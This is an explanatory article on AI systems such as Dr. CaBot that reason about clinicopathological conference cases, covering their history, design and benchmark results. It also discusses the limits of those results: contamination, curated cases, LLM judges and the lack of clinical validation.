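# AI Systems That Diagnose and Explain Medical Cases: Safety and Validation Before Clinical Use

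## What is an AI discussant, and how does it work?

An AI discussant is a computer system that takes the expert's role in a clinicopathological conference (CPC), a teaching session in which a doctor reasons aloud about a real case before the audience learns the confirmed diagnosis. A user gives the system a written case, and it returns a diagnosis and a presentation arguing for it. The system is built around a language model, an AI system that is trained on text, and often on images, and generates answers in ordinary language.

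The best-documented example is Dr. CaBot. Arjun Manrai, who teaches biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, created it with Thomas Buckley, a doctoral student in the same lab. Anyone with a Google login can try it on new cases for education and research, according to Caruso's article for the medical school, *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*.

A discussant's main task is to produce a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, with reasons for and against each. For a patient with chest pain, the list might include heart disease, a blood clot in the lungs and a problem in the oesophagus. Doctors use the whole list, not only the top diagnosis, to choose the next tests and to make sure they have ruled out the dangerous possibilities.

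### The conference

The system is named after Richard Cabot, a Massachusetts General Hospital physician who thought poorly of how doctors of his day reached their diagnoses. Proto (2011), the hospital's magazine, quotes his description of the process as "full of vagueness, groping, hedging". His remedy was to let students watch diagnoses being made. The idea of teaching from cases came from Walter Cannon, a Harvard medical student whose college roommate had encountered the method at law school. Massachusetts General Hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records* dates Cabot's version to 1900, as an exercise for third-year students. *A Better Way to Teach Medicine* (2025), from the hospital's Russell Museum, dates the conferences themselves to 1910, when Cabot and the pathologist James Homer Wright began presenting the cases of patients who had died.

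The session ran on Thursdays at noon. An expert went through the patient's history, took questions from the audience along the way, and committed to a diagnosis. The autopsy result followed, since an autopsy was then the only definitive way to confirm a diagnosis. Experts were sometimes publicly wrong, and Cabot thought this was good for them. According to the museum, a student once asked whether Cabot had considered rheumatic pneumonia. He had not, and the autopsy proved the student right. In 1978, *The New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) printed a misdiagnosis by its editor, Arnold Relman.

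Cabot started mailing the cases to about 800 paying subscribers in 1915. In October 1923 the series moved into the *Boston Medical and Surgical Journal*, which later became NEJM, and it has run ever since. More than 7,000 cases have appeared. The diagnosis, once established by autopsy, now usually comes from a biopsy, a scan or a genetic test. Since 2002 the series has also included cases in which the discussant already knows the diagnosis and has to work out the treatment.

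A modern diagnostic case follows a fixed order. The patient's own doctors present the history, the examination and the first test results. An expert who had no part in the patient's care then gives a differential diagnosis and chooses the most likely condition. The treating doctors and the pathologist only then reveal what the patient had. These cases are close to ideal for testing diagnostic systems because each one includes a hard question, an expert's worked answer and a solution that does not depend on the expert.

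The people who ran the conferences did not see them mainly as a test of getting the right diagnosis. Benjamin Castleman, who co-edited a collection of the cases in 1960, held that a logical and instructive analysis mattered more. In the rare cases where the disease was almost unguessable, he thought a wrong answer did not matter as long as the speaker had dealt well with the practical problems. Most computer evaluations have instead considered only the final answer.

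### The first machines to sit the test

INTERNIST-1, a program that researchers at the University of Pittsburgh wrote in the 1970s, shows how a program did the task before language models. Its knowledge base took 15 person-years to build and covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. For every link between a finding and a disease, the builders rated from 0 to 5 how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the program converted these ratings into points. A finding that occurs in only one disease added 80 points to that disease's score, while a finding that the disease rarely causes added 4. The program subtracted points when an expected finding was absent and when the disease did not explain an important finding. It then ranked the diseases by score and tried to distinguish the top one from its closest competitors.

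Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on 19 NEJM conferences that it had not analysed before. They chose these cases because they were difficult and the printed record was detailed enough for a computer to analyse. The program did about as well as the clinicians who had treated the patients, but worse than the expert discussants. Its makers listed its inability to explain its reasoning as one of its faults.

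A language model can write a very good talk about a case, which INTERNIST-1 could not do. But a reader with enough patience could redo INTERNIST-1's arithmetic by hand and find the step where it went wrong, and nobody can check a language model's calculation in the same way. Readers can instead check the text against the case and the literature.

### Inside Dr. CaBot

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes the full design of CaBot, which combines a base model with retrieval. The base model is the general-purpose language model on which developers build a medical system. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's o3, a "reasoning" model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, but the team used the newer GPT-5.4 for a set of rare-disease cases. Retrieval means searching a store of documents and giving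 the results to the model before it answers. Roughly, the base model supplies the medical knowledge and the ability to argue, and retrieval supplies examples and references.

In the design that Buckley and colleagues describe, CaBot uses old cases only when a user asks for an answer, and then only two at a time. NEJM Clinician, a sister publication of the journal, is therefore misleading when it describes CaBot as "trained on all published MGH Case Records". Some of these cases may well have been in the original training data of o3, the base model, but OpenAI does not publish what that data contains, which complicates the reading of any test score. Because the cases are supplied separately, the base model can be replaced while CaBot keeps its name, style and library. However, a result obtained with o3 does not automatically hold for the version with GPT-5.4.

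The user supplies the text of the case and any images. For an NEJM conference, this is the same section the human discussant gets, which leaves out later tests. Doctors have already examined the patient, ordered the first tests and decided what to write down. When the input is less complete or less organized, the system still produces a full presentation, but it may fabricate, stating findings or test results that are not in the case or citing references that do not exist. CaBot has done this when given a loosely written case.

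CaBot searches more than 6,000 past conferences for the two cases most similar to the new one. It does this with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The program compares the new case's embedding with those of the old case presentations and picks the two closest, leaving out the case under discussion. By default, it considers only conferences since 2000 that appeared within two years of the new one. The base model then receives only the "Differential Diagnosis" sections of the two old cases and an instruction to reproduce their style.

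The two examples are meant to make the output sound like an NEJM discussant. But an expert's differential also names diseases and argues for them, so the model may copy some of the content along with the style. For instance, it might give too much weight to a disease that was the right answer in an example, even though cases with similar opening pages can have quite different causes. Doctors can make the same mistake after seeing a memorable patient. The risk follows from the design, and measuring it would require comparing CaBot's answers with and without the two examples.

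**The model searches the literature.** Buckley and colleagues started from OpenAlex, an open index of published research, and kept the 204 clinical journals with an impact factor of at least 10. (Impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles.) These journals had 3,474,245 papers, of which 1,623,047 had an abstract that the system could search. The base model writes a query and gets back the five abstracts whose embeddings are closest to it. It can use the results to write a better query and search again. It can run up to 25 searches, so at most 125 abstracts inform each discussion.

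This is a sensible way to give a model something to cite, and Caruso reports that it helps CaBot avoid factual errors. It has several weak points all the same:

- More than half of the papers in the chosen journals have no abstract in the index, so the search cannot find them.
- The cut-off by impact factor removes most specialist journals. A report of a handful of patients with an unusual disease may well have appeared in one of those.
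- The model gets abstracts and not whole papers. An abstract often leaves out which patients a study excluded, or how uncertain the result was.
- Nearness in meaning is not the same as quality. A weak study on exactly the right subject can rank above a strong one that uses other words.

Retrieval helps CaBot find sources. When Buckley and colleagues asked for the source behind each of 659 clinical claims, CaBot's first ten suggestions included the paper an NEJM expert had cited 54% of the time, compared with 27% for o3 alone. Another paper may support a claim just as well, so missing the exact one the expert cited is not a serious error in itself. Still, the 54% figure is a reason to open the references rather than just count them.

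The model writes the differential from the case, the two examples and the search results. The differential is a continuous essay with citations that weighs the candidate diseases against each other and ends with the most likely one and some next steps. The team adjusted the instructions using nine cases and comments from physicians, and kept those cases out of the later evaluation. The instructions discourage bullet points and rule out introductions and conclusions, because published discussions have none.

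The medical mistakes happen at this step. The right disease may be missing from the list, or the model may give a finding too much weight. The model may also get the final diagnosis right even though its list is poor. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found a similar pattern in general-purpose models. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models did well on the final diagnosis and worse at generating the differential. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the study tested 21 models on 29 standardized cases, and that medical students scored the answers against a reference manual. The result may not apply to CaBot because, unlike an ordinary chatbot, it has examples and instructions that push it towards a full differential. But the result shows that a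 score for the final diagnosis can hide problems in the rest of the list.

The base model o3 turns the essay into code for a set of slides and a narration for each slide. Whatever does not fit on the slides is lost, and qualifications are the easiest thing to drop. The rewriting also gives the model another chance to add something that was not in the case. Buckley and colleagues tuned the prompt to make the narration sound more human, so the script is meant to announce where the argument is going and include "uh" and "um". These hesitations don't indicate how sure CaBot is, because it produces them when the prompt calls for them, whereas a listener can reasonably guess that a person who says "um" in the middle of a diagnosis is hesitating.

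OpenAI's text-to-speech model TTS-1 HD converts the script to audio, and ordinary video software combines the audio with the slides into a video of about five minutes. The noticeable fault at this stage is mispronounced medical words, which are harmless. It is more serious that the voice sounds equally confident whether a sentence is correct or invented.

Users can then ask CaBot follow-up questions. It answers these in a "fast" mode without its search tools, so any new claim comes from the base model. Users might not expect this after watching a well-referenced talk.

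In the sequence Buckley and colleagues describe, no stage compares the finished talk with the original case. A mistake made early therefore stays in while later stages improve the prose and add slides and a voice, so viewers have to check the talk themselves.

The makers cite two lines of research to explain their emphasis on presentation. In earlier experiments, doctors gained little from a language model that gave them only a diagnosis. In psychological research, people who work on a diagnosis together do better when they can see each other's reasoning. If that also holds when one of the colleagues is a machine, a system that argues its case should be more useful than one that only names a disease. Buckley and colleagues say that future studies will have to examine whether it does.

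### The Löfgren case

In July 2025, Manrai had CaBot compete against Daniel Restrepo, an expert internist at Massachusetts General Hospital, in front of students, doctors and researchers at Harvard's medical library. CaBot had six minutes to prepare, compared with six weeks for Restrepo.

The patient was a 41-year-old man who had come to hospital after about ten days of fever, body aches and swollen ankles. His shins had broken out in a sore rash, and he had passed out on two occasions. He also had a heart stent, which was only a few months old. On CT, his lungs contained small nodules and the lymph nodes in his chest were enlarged.

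Restrepo began by setting aside most of this information to focus on who the patient was, how fast the illness came on and which symptoms belonged together. The fever, the joint trouble, the rash on the legs and the enlarged lymph nodes where the airways enter the lungs seemed to belong together, and they suggested lymphoma, an infection or an autoimmune disease. Lymphoma would have developed more slowly. An unusual infection was unlikely in a man with a working immune system and no known risky travel, and it would not have explained the joint trouble. That left Löfgren syndrome, a rare acute form of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis.

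CaBot also arrived at Löfgren syndrome, but it relied much more on the scan. In its talk, CaBot noted that the nodules followed the lymphatic vessels of the lung and that there were no cavities, which might have suggested tuberculosis. It also mentioned a raised blood marker of inflammation, and a cat scratch from six months earlier as something to keep in mind. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who spoke afterwards, told the audience that very few doctors would have built the argument on the distribution of the nodules. Rodman and Restrepo are both co-authors of the CaBot paper, so his assessment was not independent. His observation is easy to check against the two talks, however, and it counts in CaBot's favour because a second opinion is most useful when it includes things the first one missed.

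The two also differed on what to do next. CaBot's plan was more aggressive and included a lymph node biopsy. Most experts think a biopsy is unnecessary in Löfgren syndrome, though the man's medical team had considered one. A biopsy costs money and carries some risk, and for the patient it would have been the most noticeable difference between the two discussants. Both named the disease correctly, so a test that scored only the diagnosis would have missed this difference.

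The man improved after receiving steroids in hospital, which fits sarcoidosis. But steroids reduce many kinds of inflammation, so his improvement is weaker confirmation of the diagnosis than autopsies provided in Cabot's time.

The Hospitalist's *Updates from the Frontier* describes another session, before a different audience, in which CaBot and Restrepo both reached the correct diagnosis. The patient was a man in his seventies with fever, back pain and a history of bladder cancer, spinal surgery and heart disease. The organisers chose these cases for demonstration, and two successes are too few to estimate how often the system is right. But they show that CaBot can perform the whole task, from raw case to finished talk, at a level that experienced doctors take seriously.

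### From a prepared case to a patient

According to Caruso, Manrai and Buckley present CaBot mainly for education, with a possible second use as a research aid, and not as a clinical tool. They say it would need further improvement, validation and protections for patient privacy before anyone could consider it for real-world care. Privacy is a concern partly because CaBot sends the text of a case through models from an outside company. This is not a problem for cases NEJM has already published, but a hospital would have to decide how to handle it before a doctor entered a patient's record.

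Buckley and colleagues suggest that systems like theirs could give quick second opinions on patients no one has been able to diagnose, and might shorten delays that now last years. Rodman goes further, telling The Hospitalist that using such tools as a second check may become a moral imperative because doctors still get diagnoses wrong so often. The Hospitalist also reports that he was running a randomized trial to show that CaBot's performance is a real skill. Manrai sounded more careful before an audience of hospital doctors. *Generative AI and Medical Diagnosis*, his slides from the talk (Manrai, 2025), lists unresolved issues, including invented content, whether the training data represent the patients, how performance changes over time, and whether there is any "clinical-grade evidence" of benefit.

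Validation and assurance are the terms for what is missing. Validation is testing whether a system works for a stated use, in stated patients and by stated users. All three must be specified, because a system can pass for one combination and fail for another. Assurance is the broader set of evidence and arguments that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes validation results and an account of what happens when the system is wrong, such as who would notice, how soon, and what harm the patient might suffer in the meantime.

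In the Löfgren demonstration, the system was used for teaching. The patient's illness was over, and the doctors in the room had no decisions to make. In a clinic, a doctor with ten minutes might use the system to help decide whether to order a biopsy for a patient whose diagnosis nobody knows. Success in the demonstration is some evidence that the system has the medical knowledge needed in a clinic, but it is not yet evidence that using it there would be safe.

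The gap arises largely because someone has already prepared the case. Cabot warned that cases "do not often come to us systematically arranged", as they do in a textbook. Bill Hersh, who teaches medical informatics at Oregon Health & Science University, said in 2026 on the podcast Practical AI in Healthcare that a polished write-up already contains somebody else's history-taking and examination, while real medicine unfolds over time. In the Löfgren case, someone had already written down the cat scratch, noted the rash and ordered the CT scan. Without the scan, CaBot would have had no nodules to base its argument on. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the conferences are highly curated and weighted towards rare diseases and odd presentations. Writing about their own program in 1982, Miller and colleagues said that researchers should not use these conferences to validate a system for clinical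 use.

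## What do high scores on published cases show?

On difficult published cases, the best language models now give the correct diagnosis more than twice as often as general doctors who took similar tests. Most of this evidence comes from CPC-Bench, a set of ten tasks that Buckley and colleagues built alongside CaBot, and from Microsoft's evaluation of a system that orders its own diagnostic tests. Two other evaluations, one of 21 models on textbook cases and one of harmful advice, reported much less favorable results. Each team measured something different, so the results conflict less than they seem to.

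### CPC-Bench

Buckley and colleagues collected all 7,102 conferences that appeared between October 1923 and February 2025. They added 1,021 quizzes from the NEJM Image Challenge, in which readers diagnose a patient from a picture and usually a short description. Most of the diagnosis tasks use only the 377 cases since 2015 that include an expert's differential.

In the basic task, a model reads the full case presentation and lists ten possible diagnoses. Three variants limit what the model sees. One leaves out the normal findings, one reveals the case one event at a time, and one provides only the images and tables. In other tasks, the model plans the next test, gives the evidence for and against each diagnosis, finds the source of a clinical claim, and answers multiple-choice questions about the text or the images. The tenth task is the Image Challenge.

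To release a case in stages, the team needed to know where each stage began. Ten internal medicine physicians, five of them still in training, annotated 20 case reports each, with two physicians on every case. They marked the separate events in the patient's course, such as a period at home six months before admission, and labelled test results as abnormal or explicitly normal. The team used these annotations to develop and check an automatic method based on o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. This method labelled 937 cases, so the stage boundaries in most cases came from a model.

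Multiple-choice answers are scored against an answer key. For the lists of diagnoses, another language model, GPT-4.1, checks whether the correct diagnosis appears and at what position. Top-1 accuracy is how often the correct diagnosis comes first, and top-10 accuracy is how often it appears anywhere in the ten.

The table gives o3's results from the first version of *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (2025). The 95% intervals show how much each score might be off simply because the number of cases is limited.

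| Task | Number of items | o3's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, correct diagnosis first | 377 | 60% | 55–65% |
| Full text, correct diagnosis in the first ten | 377 | 84% | 80–87% |
| First event only, correct diagnosis in the list | 377 | 27% | 22–32% |
| Appropriate next test | 377 | 98% | 96–99% |
| Multiple-choice questions on the text | 1,851 | 88% | 86–89% |
| Image Challenge, all questions | 1,021 | 82% | 80–85% |
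| Image Challenge, picture without description | 230 | 67% | 60–73% |
| Multiple-choice questions on case images | 1,914 | 72% | 70–74% |
| Images and tables only, correct diagnosis first | 356 | 19% | 15–23% |
| Images and tables only, correct diagnosis in the first ten | 356 | 40% | 34–45% |

The 60% and 84% are o3's scores without the library of old cases or the literature search that CaBot uses. In the current version of the paper, CaBot scored 81% across the text tasks, compared with 76% for o3. These totals combine several tasks, so the 81% is not the share of patients CaBot diagnosed correctly. CaBot's largest known advantage over o3 is in finding references, so some of the five-point difference may come from that rather than from better diagnosis.

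The 98% for choosing the next test also needs careful reading, because the scoring penalizes a system for omitting an important test but not for ordering too many. The judge gives full marks to a plan that includes every test the patient's doctors ordered, even if it includes many others. A different plan that would have helped gets partial credit. CaBot's lymph node biopsy in the Löfgren case would not have lowered its score on this measure.

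The staged cases are closer to what a doctor faces early on. A case has about eight events on average, and after the first one o3's list contained the correct diagnosis in 27% of cases. By the fifth event this had risen by 29 percentage points (interval 22 to 36) to roughly 56%, still well below the 84% it reached with the whole presentation. GPT-4o, an older model, started at 24% but gained only 15 points. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o therefore seems to come from using information that other people have gathered, and a patient at a first appointment has usually not reached the fifth event.

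### Reading the images

The current version of the paper reports a score of 68% on the image tasks, well below the scores for text. Scores varied widely between specialties. On Image Challenge questions without a description, o3 got 76% right in dermatology (66% to 84%) but only 55% in radiology (43% to 67%). On the questions about case images, it got 77% right for microscope slides of tissue (74% to 80%) and 51% for cardiology images (40% to 62%). Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20%. A score near 50% shows some ability to read a heart scan or tracing, but not enough for a hospital to rely on.

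Text can also make a model seem better at reading images than it is. When o3 had only the images and tables from a conference, it put the correct diagnosis first in 19% of cases, compared with 60% when it had the full text. Some other models have scored well on medical imaging tests without receiving the images. If CaBot receives a radiologist's written report along with a scan, it can work from the radiologist's description, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it could have read the scan on its own.

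### A system that orders its own tests

In CPC-Bench, the patient's doctors have already chosen the tests, and the model only has to interpret the results. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) removed this help. They turned 304 consecutive NEJM conferences from 2017 to 2025 into a benchmark called SDBench. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order specific tests, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

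A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the complete case, including the answer, and releases only what the player requests. If the player orders a test that the real doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. The team had first tried answering "Not Available", but players could infer from this that they were on the wrong track. A third model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or more counts as correct because treatment based on such a diagnosis would be largely the same. The program also estimates the cost of the investigations from US prices and a flat $300 for each doctor's visit.

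Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses the tests that would best separate them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. This can help, as in the case of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, the language model o3 fixed on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered a poisoning in hospital from the start, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

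MAI-DxO running on o3 diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at about $2,400 per case. With several panels working in parallel, accuracy rose to 85.5% and the cost to $7,184. Without orchestration, o3 scored 78.6% at $7,850, so nearly all of the diagnostic ability was already in o3, and the panel mostly lowered the cost. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel than o3 did.

The 21 doctors in the comparison averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. They had a median of 12 years' experience, and all were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. They worked alone through a text chat and spent about 12 minutes on each case. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, partly because a search could have turned up the published case. That reason is fair, but the ban also removed tools that a working doctor would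 use on a baffling case.

The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO scored 83%, and International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) gives 36% for doctors who could use references. Doctors without references scored 22%, according to 박's report for the Korean news site iNews24, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). The preprint's ban on references therefore handicapped doctors by perhaps 14 points, but doctors with references still scored 47 points below MAI-DxO. The new version also includes a set of emergency cases, on which the system scored 80% and doctors 47% (박, 2026).

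### Two less flattering tests

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case covers a differential diagnosis, tests, a final diagnosis and treatment, and every question is "select all that apply". The models were weakest on the differential questions, where they often failed more than 80% of the time, although their overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%.

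Both figures can be true because of how the questions were scored. To pass a question, a model had to include every correct option and leave out every incorrect one. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each of them correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. A model that fails 80% of questions can therefore still produce differentials that are mostly right. Leaving out a diagnosis is still a real weakness if it is the dangerous one, but the failure rate does not show how often that happened.

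Rao and colleagues also introduced a combined score, PrIME-LLM. They plotted each model's accuracy in five categories as a pentagon and divided its area by that of a pentagon representing perfect accuracy. This penalizes uneven performance, as intended, but it also makes the score lower than the model's typical accuracy. Because area grows with the square of length, a model with 88% accuracy in every category would score only about 0.77. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.78, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 0.64, which corresponds to roughly 80% in each category. Reading 0.78 as "78% correct" would therefore underestimate the model.

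NOHARM, the other test, is about possible harm to the patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) chose 100 cases across ten specialties from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. They altered details to protect the patients' identities. For each case they listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 (doing it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm).

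The test can therefore catch both bad advice and the omission of vital advice. Following a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Tools that search medical sources before answering did best, which is encouraging for designs like CaBot's, although Wu and colleagues did not test CaBot itself. They also calculated that if the doctor did nothing at all, severe harm could have followed in 37% of cases, more than with any model they tested. This comparison matters for health services with long waits for specialists, where a patient may get no advice for months.

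The omissions figure comes from a strict grader, which often counts an action as missing when the model implied it but did not state it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a consultant to spell out.

### Why the results differ

The results differ mainly because the studies set different tasks. An AI system that lists the correct disease eighth, behind seven poor suggestions, gets full marks for top-10 accuracy in CPC-Bench. The same list could fail in the study by Rao and colleagues because of the poor suggestions. It might not matter much in NOHARM, where the score depends on what the system tells the doctor to do. A system could name the disease correctly and still fail to tell the doctor to stop a dangerous drug.

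The model version also matters a great deal. GPT-3.5 solved 44% of the conferences by the top-10 measure, while o3, with no extra medical training, solved 84%. In the 21-model study, models built for step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.76 on the combined score and the others 0.67. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search to compare the base models, and they included several models that were already old. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how a current system would perform with reasoning turned on and able to search a library. Several generations of models have also followed o3, and today's systems would probably score higher on the same cases.

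Which scores matter depends on where the system will be used, and better models will not change that. Top-1 accuracy and the quality of the differential are reasonable measures for a teaching conference. A clinic also needs to know about omissions, unnecessary tests and harm, and CPC-Bench measures almost none of these.

### The cases are curated

The case conferences are tidier than real patient records and weighted towards rare diseases. Nori and colleagues also acknowledge that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure false positives. A system that suspected a rare tumour behind every headache would not lose marks on that test, but in primary care it would frighten patients and send many for unnecessary scans.

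Two of the tasks that Buckley and colleagues built partly test how much this curation matters. Releasing the case in stages made a large difference. Removing the normal findings lowered top-1 accuracy by only 4 to 5 points on average, so the models did not depend heavily on the hints that such findings contain. For example, "there was no lymphadenopathy" shows that an experienced doctor thought it worth checking for swollen lymph nodes. But the cases still included the abnormal findings, which somebody also had to look for. The team also tried CaBot on patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, whose illnesses earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose.

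SDBench goes further by making the player request each finding. But the gatekeeper has the diagnosis when it makes up test results, so its replies might give the player unintended hints. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's replies. The physicians flagged eight as potentially problematic but concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

The strongest evidence on this question comes from cases that nobody wrote up for teaching. In a separate study of emergency patients in Boston, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) adds that the researchers graded the diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission. The model still did better than physicians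 on real records, but its 12-point lead was much smaller than on the conferences. NOHARM also gives reason to be cautious about high scores, because every model did worse when Wu and colleagues changed details that should not have affected the advice.

### The models may have seen the answers

Contamination is the presence of test cases or their answers in a model's training data. A model that has memorized a case may appear to be reasoning about it. Contamination is a risk here because o3's training data is secret. NEJM keeps the cases behind a paywall, but copies or summaries may still have reached the training data.

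Buckley and colleagues tested for memorization by comparing each model's performance on cases from before and after its training cut-off, and found it was similar. The cut-off for o3 was the end of May 2024, and the benchmark ends in February 2025. If conferences appeared at an even rate, only about 28 of the 377 cases date from after the cut-off. With so few cases, a score of 84% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The comparison makes it unlikely that o3's score rests mainly on memory, but a benefit of five or ten points could easily go unnoticed.

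As a second check, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases and did not run the system on them until they had finished designing it. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training cut-offs, and the systems did about as well on them as on the older ones. The doctors were tested on the same 56 cases, so memorization is a poor explanation for the gap between the doctors' scores and the systems' scores.

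Wu and colleagues kept part of NOHARM private, which is a better safeguard for the future. They also made two models memorize the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones, so this kind of memorization would be easy to detect. None of the models they evaluated showed this pattern. Contamination matters least for the poor results in the 21-model study. Its cases came from the MSD Manual and are on the web, but training on them should have raised a model's scores.

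### Which doctors is the system better than?

The size of AI's lead depends heavily on which doctors it is compared with. Buckley and colleagues compared o3's scores with doctors' scores of 24% for top-1 and 45% for top-10. The doctors' scores came from an earlier study in which 20 internal medicine physicians worked on 302 conferences and could search freely online. The comparison is informative, but o3 and the physicians did not work on identical sets of cases.

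The experts who spoke at the conferences are a much harder standard. Buckley and colleagues extracted the discussant's diagnosis from 5,673 cases going back to 1923 and compared it with the answers of two models. For cases from the 2000s and 2010s, o3 was right 87% of the time and the experts 86%. For cases from the 1970s, the figures were 85% and 82%. On these cases, o3 is far ahead of a general internist working alone and roughly level with a specialist chosen by the hospital and given time to prepare. The comparison may favour o3 a little, because older cases are the most likely to have been in a model's training data.

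The Microsoft comparison has the same limitation. 박 cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors were internists or generalists, whereas a hospital would give such a case to specialists or a team. Nori and colleagues also raise this point and leave open whether the system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital's worth. They argue that no single doctor could be expected to master such a range of diseases, and that the gains may matter most where specialists are scarce. A rural doctor with nobody to call is a realistic user, and the comparison with a lone generalist is relevant there, though it would not be at Massachusetts General Hospital.

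Buckley and colleagues say that several CPC-Bench tasks have no large human baseline. Without one, a score of 51% on cardiology images is hard to interpret, since a cardiologist might score 95% and an internist 60%. Rao and colleagues compared the models with an answer key and with each other, so their study also cannot show how often a practising doctor would have selected every correct option.

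### The judge is a model too

In CPC-Bench, a language model judges whether each list of diagnoses contains the correct one. Buckley and colleagues checked its judgments against those of physicians on 1,467 lists from earlier studies and found 86% agreement, which they describe as high concordance. The model and physicians disagreed on the other 14%, which is a lot when the result being measured is itself a percentage, and the published intervals do not account for this disagreement.

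The effect depends on the direction of the errors. Sensitivity here is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If T is the true score, then:

reported score = sensitivity × T + (1 − specificity) × (1 − T)

Solving for T gives:

T = (reported score − (1 − specificity)) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The paper also reports an F1 score of 89%, which combines the share of correct answers that the judge accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. Together with the 86%, this implies that the judge rightly accepted about 57% of the lists, rightly rejected about 29% and got 14% wrong. The figures don't show how the 14% divides between wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. The table applies five splits consistent with the figures to a reported score of 60%.

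| Assumed direction of the judge's errors | Sensitivity | Specificity | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All too lenient | 100% | 68% | 41% |
| Two-thirds too lenient | 92% | 76% | 53% |
| Evenly divided | 89% | 81% | 59% |
| Two-thirds too strict | 86% | 86% | 64% |
| All too strict | 80% | 100% | 75% |

If the errors are evenly divided, they almost cancel out, and the true score is close to 60%. The extremes are unlikely, but a shift of five or more points in either direction is quite possible. Even the lowest estimate puts o3 well above the 24% that physicians reached in the earlier study. The calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on o3's answers as on the older lists, which nobody can be sure of.

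If the judge model is equally error-prone for all the models it grades, their scores will be closer together than their true accuracies. For example, o3 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet scored 84% and 69% in top-10 accuracy, a gap of 15 points. If the judge was equally likely to misgrade correct and incorrect diagnoses, the true gap would be about 21 points. The ranking becomes doubtful only if the judge favours one system, which is a reasonable worry here because the judge, GPT-4.1, and o3 both come from OpenAI. In SDBench, o3 graded its own diagnoses.

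Nori and colleagues had physicians regrade 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. The physicians disagreed with the judge on five of the 112, and in four of those the judge had been too strict. Wu and colleagues tried graders from different companies, and OpenAI's models still did best when Claude and Gemini models did the grading. Agreement between their grader and physicians was 0.80, and agreement among the physicians was 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some apparent judge error is therefore disagreement that would remain if physicians did all the grading.

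## Why are rare diseases the hardest test?

A rare disease is usually defined as one that affects fewer than 1 in 2,000 people. More than 7,000 are known, so most doctors will see any particular one at most a few times in a career. Diagnosis is therefore delayed by four to eight years on average, according to the systematic review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. During that time, many patients go through repeated evaluations and unnecessary tests while the disease progresses without proper treatment.

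Rare diseases are probably the best argument for an AI discussant. A language model has been trained on text about far more diseases than any doctor will see, and its suggestion only has to be good enough to prompt the right test. Older software already showed some promise. In *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019) tested Ada DX, a program that reasons with probabilities, on 93 past rare-disease cases. In 50 of them, the program had the correct disease among its top five suggestions before the doctors made the diagnosis. Nobody acted on those suggestions, so the study only shows how much time the program might have saved.

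A system's errors are also hardest to catch when the disease is rare. The model has less text to learn from, there are few patients to test it on, and the doctor reading its answer may never have heard of the disease.

### CaBot on undiagnosed patients

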